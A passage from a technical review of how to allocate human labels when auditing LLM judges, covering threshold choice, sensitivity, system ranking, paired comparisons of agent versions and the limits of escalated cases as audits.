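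An earlier audit can therefore replace a pilot, provided the auditor still labels new outputs from every band and does not set any quota too low because of the old rates. The earlier audit is most useful when the judge, the grading instructions and the types of output have stayed the same. If the new system gives longer answers or attempts different tasks, the auditor should move the quotas closer to proportional allocation.

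Even when a new pilot works, it may reduce variance only slightly. Ameur and colleagues also tested a two-round audit that set a minimum chance of selection for every run and used a random pilot to adjust the rest. With 20,000 runs, its variance was 7.6% above the lowest possible, almost the same as the 7.7% for auditing all runs at an equal rate. The excess fell to 3.8% with 100,000 runs and 1.8% with 500,000. The best possible improvement was small, and the pilot achieved most of it only in a very large audit.

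### Replaying past audits

Replaying past audits that have complete human labels could show whether earlier labels improve quotas. Each procedure should have the same total budget, which should cover every label it requests, including those in the pilot. Liu and colleagues recommend including both proportional and score-only quotas in the comparison and combining labels the same way for each.

For LLM judges, the replay should estimate the error rate at the threshold in use and follow the order in which the audits took place. It would test quotas based on the first system's labels on the second system, and compare them with quotas based on a pilot on the second system. This would measure how much precision an auditor loses by relying on old labels.

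Most past audits are too small for such a test because the auditor labelled only a few hundred outputs. A band with a 0.2% error rate would need 5,000 labelled outputs to contain about ten errors. Companies that run the same judge for months could collect that many by adding a random sample from every band at each audit and having two people review each output independently. If learned quotas then beat both fixed alternatives across several systems, with intervals that contain the true error rate about 95% of the time, the extra round of labelling would be worthwhile.

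## How the purpose of the audit changes where labels should go

Most of the calculations so far compare allocations by how precisely they estimate the overall error rate. An auditor with a different question may need a very different allocation, so part of the dispute between the two views is about what the audit is for.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a developer is thinking of raising the threshold from t1 to t2. Verdicts change only for outputs that score at least t1 but less than t2, which the judge used to pass and would now fail. Let y be 1 if humans would pass an output and 0 if they would fail it. If y is 1, a correct pass becomes a false fail, which adds an error. If y is 0, a false pass becomes a correct fail, which removes one. Each output in the range therefore changes the number of errors by 2y − 1, and with N outputs in total,

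change in error rate = (sum of (2y − 1) over outputs scored between t1 and t2) / N

Raising the threshold reduces errors if humans would fail more than half of the outputs that score between the old and new thresholds. Errors outside that range are the same at both thresholds, so the error rates in the confident bands don't affect the comparison.

In the 10,000-output example, suppose the borderline scores run from 0.3 to 0.7 and the developer considers raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. This would change the verdicts on 500 outputs, of which humans would pass 300 and fail 200. The judge would make 100 more errors, so its error rate would rise from 6.7% to 7.7%.

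Proportional allocation puts only 25 labels in this range, and the standard error of the estimated change is 0.98 points, too large to show the direction of the change reliably. The 50/400/50 split, which was worse than a simple random sample for the overall error rate, puts about 200 labels there and has a standard error of 0.35 points. An auditor who only wanted to compare these two thresholds could label all 500 outputs in the range and get the exact change.

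The same labels also work when one kind of error is worse than the other. If a false pass is four times as bad as a false fail, raising the threshold adds 300 false fails but removes 200 false passes, which are as bad as 800 false fails. The change is therefore worthwhile even though it increases the number of errors.

When several thresholds are possible, the auditor should spread the labels over the whole range from the lowest to the highest. This range may need to be wide. The lenient judge described earlier scored items 20 points too high, so its best threshold was 80 instead of 60. Labels on items scored between 55 and 65 would show that the threshold should go up, but not how far.

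A similar argument applies to two judges that grade the same outputs. *AB/BA analysis* (2022), a study of models that detect spoken keywords, notes that you can decide which of two models is better by labelling only the recordings on which they disagree. Estimating either model's false positive rate also requires labels where they agree. In its example, the models disagree on 10% of recordings, and Neyman allocation gives those recordings only about 17% of the labels.

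*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) describes an exception. When classifiers accept their most confident predictions first, two that make identical predictions can still differ in quality, because one may be more confident in the correct ones. An auditor comparing judges that escalate their least confident verdicts therefore also needs labels on items where the judges agree.

Choosing the threshold for escalating a verdict also requires labels from the task at hand. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a system that accepts Jev's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise uses GPT-6. The researchers repeatedly chose the threshold on a sample from 1,850 pairs of answers and tested it on the rest. When they used only the sample's estimated accuracy, the system lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of draws, however many labels they used. A more cautious rule, based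 on a lower bound, reduced that share to about 5% with 96 or 192 labels. Setting separate thresholds for the two benchmarks in the data reduced it to 0.6% with 96 labels, because a single threshold had mostly reflected the larger and easier benchmark and let through errors on the other.

### False passes among accepted outputs

A developer who publishes every output the judge passes may want to know what share of those outputs a human would fail. This share is one minus the precision that Bennett and Carvalho estimated. In the running example, the judge passes 5,000 outputs, and 380 of them (7.6%) are false passes.

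Labels below the threshold contribute nothing to this estimate. Proportional allocation puts half its labels there and gives a standard error of 1.53 percentage points. If the auditor instead puts all 500 labels above the threshold and divides them by Neyman allocation, 109 go to the borderline outputs that the judge passed and 391 to the clear passes. This reduces the standard error to 1.01 points.

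This very unequal allocation favours the clear passes, which make up 90% of the accepted outputs and contain 180 of the 380 false passes. If the judge were wrong on only 0.2% of clear passes, the best split would be 275 borderline outputs and 225 clear passes. Unlike the choice of threshold, this estimate depends heavily on how often the judge is wrong when it is confident.

### Sensitivity and missed passes

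Estimating sensitivity also requires labels below the threshold, because its denominator includes every output that humans would pass. In the example, humans would pass 4,910 outputs and the judge passes 4,620 of those, so its sensitivity is 94.1%. The judge fails the other 290, including 90 among the clear fails.

Finding another human-passed output above the threshold adds one to both the numerator and the denominator of sensitivity, which barely changes a ratio already close to 1. Finding one below the threshold adds only to the denominator and changes the ratio about 16 times as much. The best split for estimating sensitivity is therefore 333 clear fails, 130 borderline outputs below the threshold, eight borderline outputs above it and 29 clear passes. For estimating specificity, most of the labels should go above the threshold instead.

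The table compares standard errors, in percentage points, for 500 labels. The first three splits divide the borderline labels evenly between the two sides of the threshold.

| Target | Proportional: 225 / 50 / 225 | Neyman for the error rate: 157 / 122 / 221 | 50 / 400 / 50 | Best split for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.55 | 0.90 |
| Change in error rate, threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0 |
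| False passes among accepted outputs | 1.53 | 1.34 | 2.52 | 1.01 |
| Sensitivity | 1.24 | 1.14 | 1.75 | 0.81 |

Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate a test's sensitivity. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* suggests checking a random sample of people who tested negative, large enough to include enough false negatives. In its main example, the checked sample included only 97 of the 6,745 people who tested negative. The paper warns that statistical corrections work poorly when the data contain few false negatives.

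An auditor who wants to correct a judge's pass rate needs both sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of, for example, ten human-passed and ten human-failed outputs, and then choose how many more of each to collect. By their variance formula, the numbers of human-passed and human-failed outputs should be in proportion to

true pass rate × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)) and (1 − true pass rate) × √(specificity × (1 − specificity))

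If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, about 40% of the labelled outputs should be human passes when the true pass rate is 50%, and about 85% when it is 90%. The auditor doesn't know the human labels in advance, and can only make human passes or fails more likely by sampling on the judge's score. This also changes the mix of judge verdicts, so the auditor must weight the labels before calculating sensitivity or specificity.

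### Picking the best of several systems

More precise estimates for most systems do not always make it easier to pick the best one. Liu and colleagues ranked the 19 AttributedQA systems by the share of their answers that humans accepted, using 250 labels per system on answers to the same 1,000 questions. Setting the quotas from the scores lowered the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, as described earlier, but made the ranking worse.

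| Quotas and estimate | Pairs of systems in the wrong order | Best system chosen | Share of true top three found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 6.68% | 99.07% | 96.16% |
| Score-based | 6.85% | 97.21% | 94.49% |
| Half learned, half score-only, with Pooling | 5.99% | 99.40% | 95.86% |
| Half learned, half proportional, with Pooling | 6.27% | 99.29% | 96.25% |

With 100 labels per system, score-based quotas led to the wrong winner 14.21% of the time, compared with 10.10% for proportional quotas. With 350 labels, both rates were below 1%.

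One reason is that precision matters most for the systems near the top. The true winner was RTR + reranking, with 71.4% of its answers accepted, followed by RTR-10 with 65.5%. RTR + reranking was one of the two systems for which score-based quotas had failed badly, and better estimates for systems far down the ranking could not make up for that.

The other reason is that ranking depends on the difference between two estimates:

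Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Liu and colleagues used the same random ordering of questions to select questions for every system. When two systems are compared, if the selected questions happen to be easy, both estimates are too high and much of the error cancels in the difference. Score-based quotas made the systems' errors less similar, which accounted for about 80% of the increase in the average variance of the difference between two systems' estimates. For the winner and its two closest rivals, most of the increase came from the variances of the individual estimates.

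When each system had its own random order, score-based quotas misordered slightly fewer pairs than proportional quotas but picked the best system less often (96.04% of the time, compared with 98.04%). Using the same questions for every system raised the figure for proportional quotas to 99.07% without extra labels.

The two mixtures in the table suggest that a pilot can help with ranking. The half-proportional mixture did slightly better than plain proportional quotas on all three measures. These results come from one set of systems in which the best led by almost six points, so they could differ when the lead is smaller.

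### Comparing two versions of one system

Comparing two versions of a system is harder than comparing two thresholds, because the versions produce different outputs. A judge may pass both outputs when humans would pass only one, so tasks where the judge gives both versions the same verdict can still affect the comparison.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested how well a fixed judge compares successive versions of coding agents. The main data came from 35 agents that had tried to fix the same 250 software issues from SWE-bench Verified. Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions in advance and had three judges (GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash) assess the agents' patches. The reference labels came from software tests, not from human reviewers.

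This gave 60 comparisons, one for each judge and pair. In eight of them, the judge's 95% interval showed an improvement while the interval from the tests was inconclusive. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved to a new configuration with higher effort, its success rate on the tests changed by −0.4 points, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts showed a gain of 9.6 points. These eight improvements could still be real, since the success rate on the tests also rose in six of them. In three other comparisons, the judge missed an improvement that the tests detected.

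Li also found a clear reversal in a smaller study of customer-service agents. On retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by the benchmark's measure, but 17.8 points higher by GPT-6 Sol's verdicts. Claude often called a tool and replied to the customer in the same turn, which broke a written policy that the benchmark did not check. GPT-6 Sol cited this rule in 31.7% of the cases where it rejected a Claude conversation that the benchmark had counted as a success. An auditor therefore has to decide what counts as success before choosing where to put labels.

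All three judges accepted failed patches more often when the patches came from stronger coding agents, even on the same issues. This error can distort a comparison when a new version is stronger than the old one. Li tried to correct for judge errors using the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the old version, but the correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

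The denominator in this correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, had a median of only 0.19 to 0.38, depending on the judge, so small changes in the judge's error rates had large effects. Sampling noise alone does not explain the increase in error in the corrected estimates, which was much greater than in Li's simulations of judges with constant error rates. The increase also varied between judges, and for Claude Opus 5.5, on a partial sample, the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

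A paired audit avoids this problem. The auditor draws tasks at random, labels both versions' outputs on each task, and averages the differences. Li simulated such audits with 80 tasks and compared the widths of their 95% intervals, in percentage points. AgentRewardBench is a set of web-agent runs with expert human labels.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | AgentRewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random tasks, reference labels only | 14.9 | 15.8 |
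| Random tasks, PPI correction | 19.8 | 17.6 |
| Random tasks, PPI++ correction | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| More labels where the judge's two verdicts differ | 15.0 | 14.6 |

Oversampling tasks with different verdicts should help if the true outcomes also differ on those tasks. On SWE-bench, the correlation between the judged and true differences was 0.21, and oversampling gave no benefit. On AgentRewardBench, where the correlation was 0.46, oversampling beat the plain audit but not PPI++. An auditor should therefore not assume that labels are most useful on tasks with different verdicts.

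Even a good paired audit needs many labels when the two versions have similar success rates. Suppose their outcomes differ on 25% of tasks and their success rates differ by five points. Li calculates that an auditor with a pool of 300 tasks would need to label about 217 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or 202 with a judge as informative as those on AgentRewardBench. To draw a conclusion about future tasks as well, the auditor would need about 778 pairs without the judge and 613 with it.

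The software tests can be wrong. GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample of patches and disputed the test result for 23% of the failing patches that most judges had accepted. Its disputes were not concentrated on the stronger agents, so faulty tests are a less likely explanation for the pattern, but no human has checked these patches.

### Finding failures to fix

A developer may care more about collecting as many judge errors as possible than about estimating how common they are. The borderline band is then the better place to look. In the running example, 100 labels would yield about 40 errors there but only four among the clear passes.

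Errors among the clear passes may still be more valuable to find than errors near the threshold. The developer can send borderline outputs to human reviewers, but confident false passes go out unchecked, and a second judge often makes the same mistakes. These errors may also share a cause that the developer can fix, such as a bias toward a particular tone or a convention that the criteria assume but don't state.

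Suppose one such cause produces 60 of the 180 false passes among the 4,500 clear passes. A random sample of 50 clear passes has a 49% chance of containing at least one of those 60, compared with 95% for a sample of 225. A developer who suspects a particular cause can search for it directly, such as by reading the longest answers with scores far from the threshold. Errors found this way are useful examples, but their share of the outputs read can't be used to estimate the judge's error rate.

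The best examples to label for improving a judge can differ from the best ones for measuring it. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* notes that the best samples for evaluation focus on data where the model's performance is most uncertain. Active learning, which chooses examples to label for training, instead favours those likely to improve the model.

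Tax authorities have to search for errors and measure them at the same time. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) studied how the US Internal Revenue Service could choose audits that recover unpaid tax while still estimating how much goes unpaid overall. Choosing only the most promising cases substantially biased the overall estimate. Combining random and focused audits collected revenue more efficiently and kept the estimate accurate. An auditor of an LLM judge can similarly combine a targeted search with a random sample from every score band.

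### Why escalated cases are not an audit

Many systems send an output to a person when the judge's score is near the threshold. This produces a steady supply of human labels, but those labels alone are not enough to estimate how often the judge is wrong.

Suppose reviewers check all 1,000 borderline outputs in the running example and find 400 errors, a rate of 40%. Assuming that all the other verdicts are correct gives an overall error rate of 4.0%, but the true rate is 6.7%. The labels alone are consistent with any overall rate from 4% to 94%, because nobody has checked the other 9,000 outputs. Weighting can't correct the estimate, since the confident outputs had no chance of being selected.

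The judge's sensitivity would also be underestimated, at 60% instead of 94.1%, because the judge passed only 300 of the 500 escalated outputs that humans pass. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* describes the same error in medicine. Some patients with a positive exercise stress test have their arteries imaged, but very few with a negative one do. Calculating the test's accuracy only from imaged patients biases both the true and false positive rates.

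Escalated labels are still useful in an audit. If reviewers have already checked the whole borderline band by the same criteria and without seeing the judge's verdicts, the auditor can put all 500 audit labels in the confident bands. Neyman allocation would give 208 to the clear fails and 292 to the clear passes. The standard error of the judge's estimated overall error rate would be 0.68 points, compared with 0.90 for the best split of 500 labels across all three bands.

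Escalation also changes which error rate matters. If people decide every borderline case correctly, the remaining errors are the 270 in the confident bands, or 2.7% of all outputs. An auditor who wants to know how well the whole process works then needs no more labels near the threshold.

The table lists a suitable allocation for each purpose.

| Purpose of the audit | Where to put the labels |
|---|---|
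| Estimate the overall error rate or human pass rate | Every band, in proportion to size or moderately more where outcomes vary most |
| Choose between two thresholds | Only outputs scored between them |
| Choose between two judges that grade the same outputs | Only outputs on which their verdicts differ |
| Estimate false passes among accepted outputs | Only above the threshold, with enough clear passes |
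| Estimate sensitivity | Mostly below the threshold, with some above it |
| Pick the best of several systems | The same questions for every system where possible, with proportional quotas as the default |
| Compare two versions of one system | Random tasks, with both versions' outputs labelled |
| Find failures to fix | A targeted search that includes confident passes, plus a separate random sample |
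| Measure a process that escalates all borderline outputs | A random sample from each confident band |
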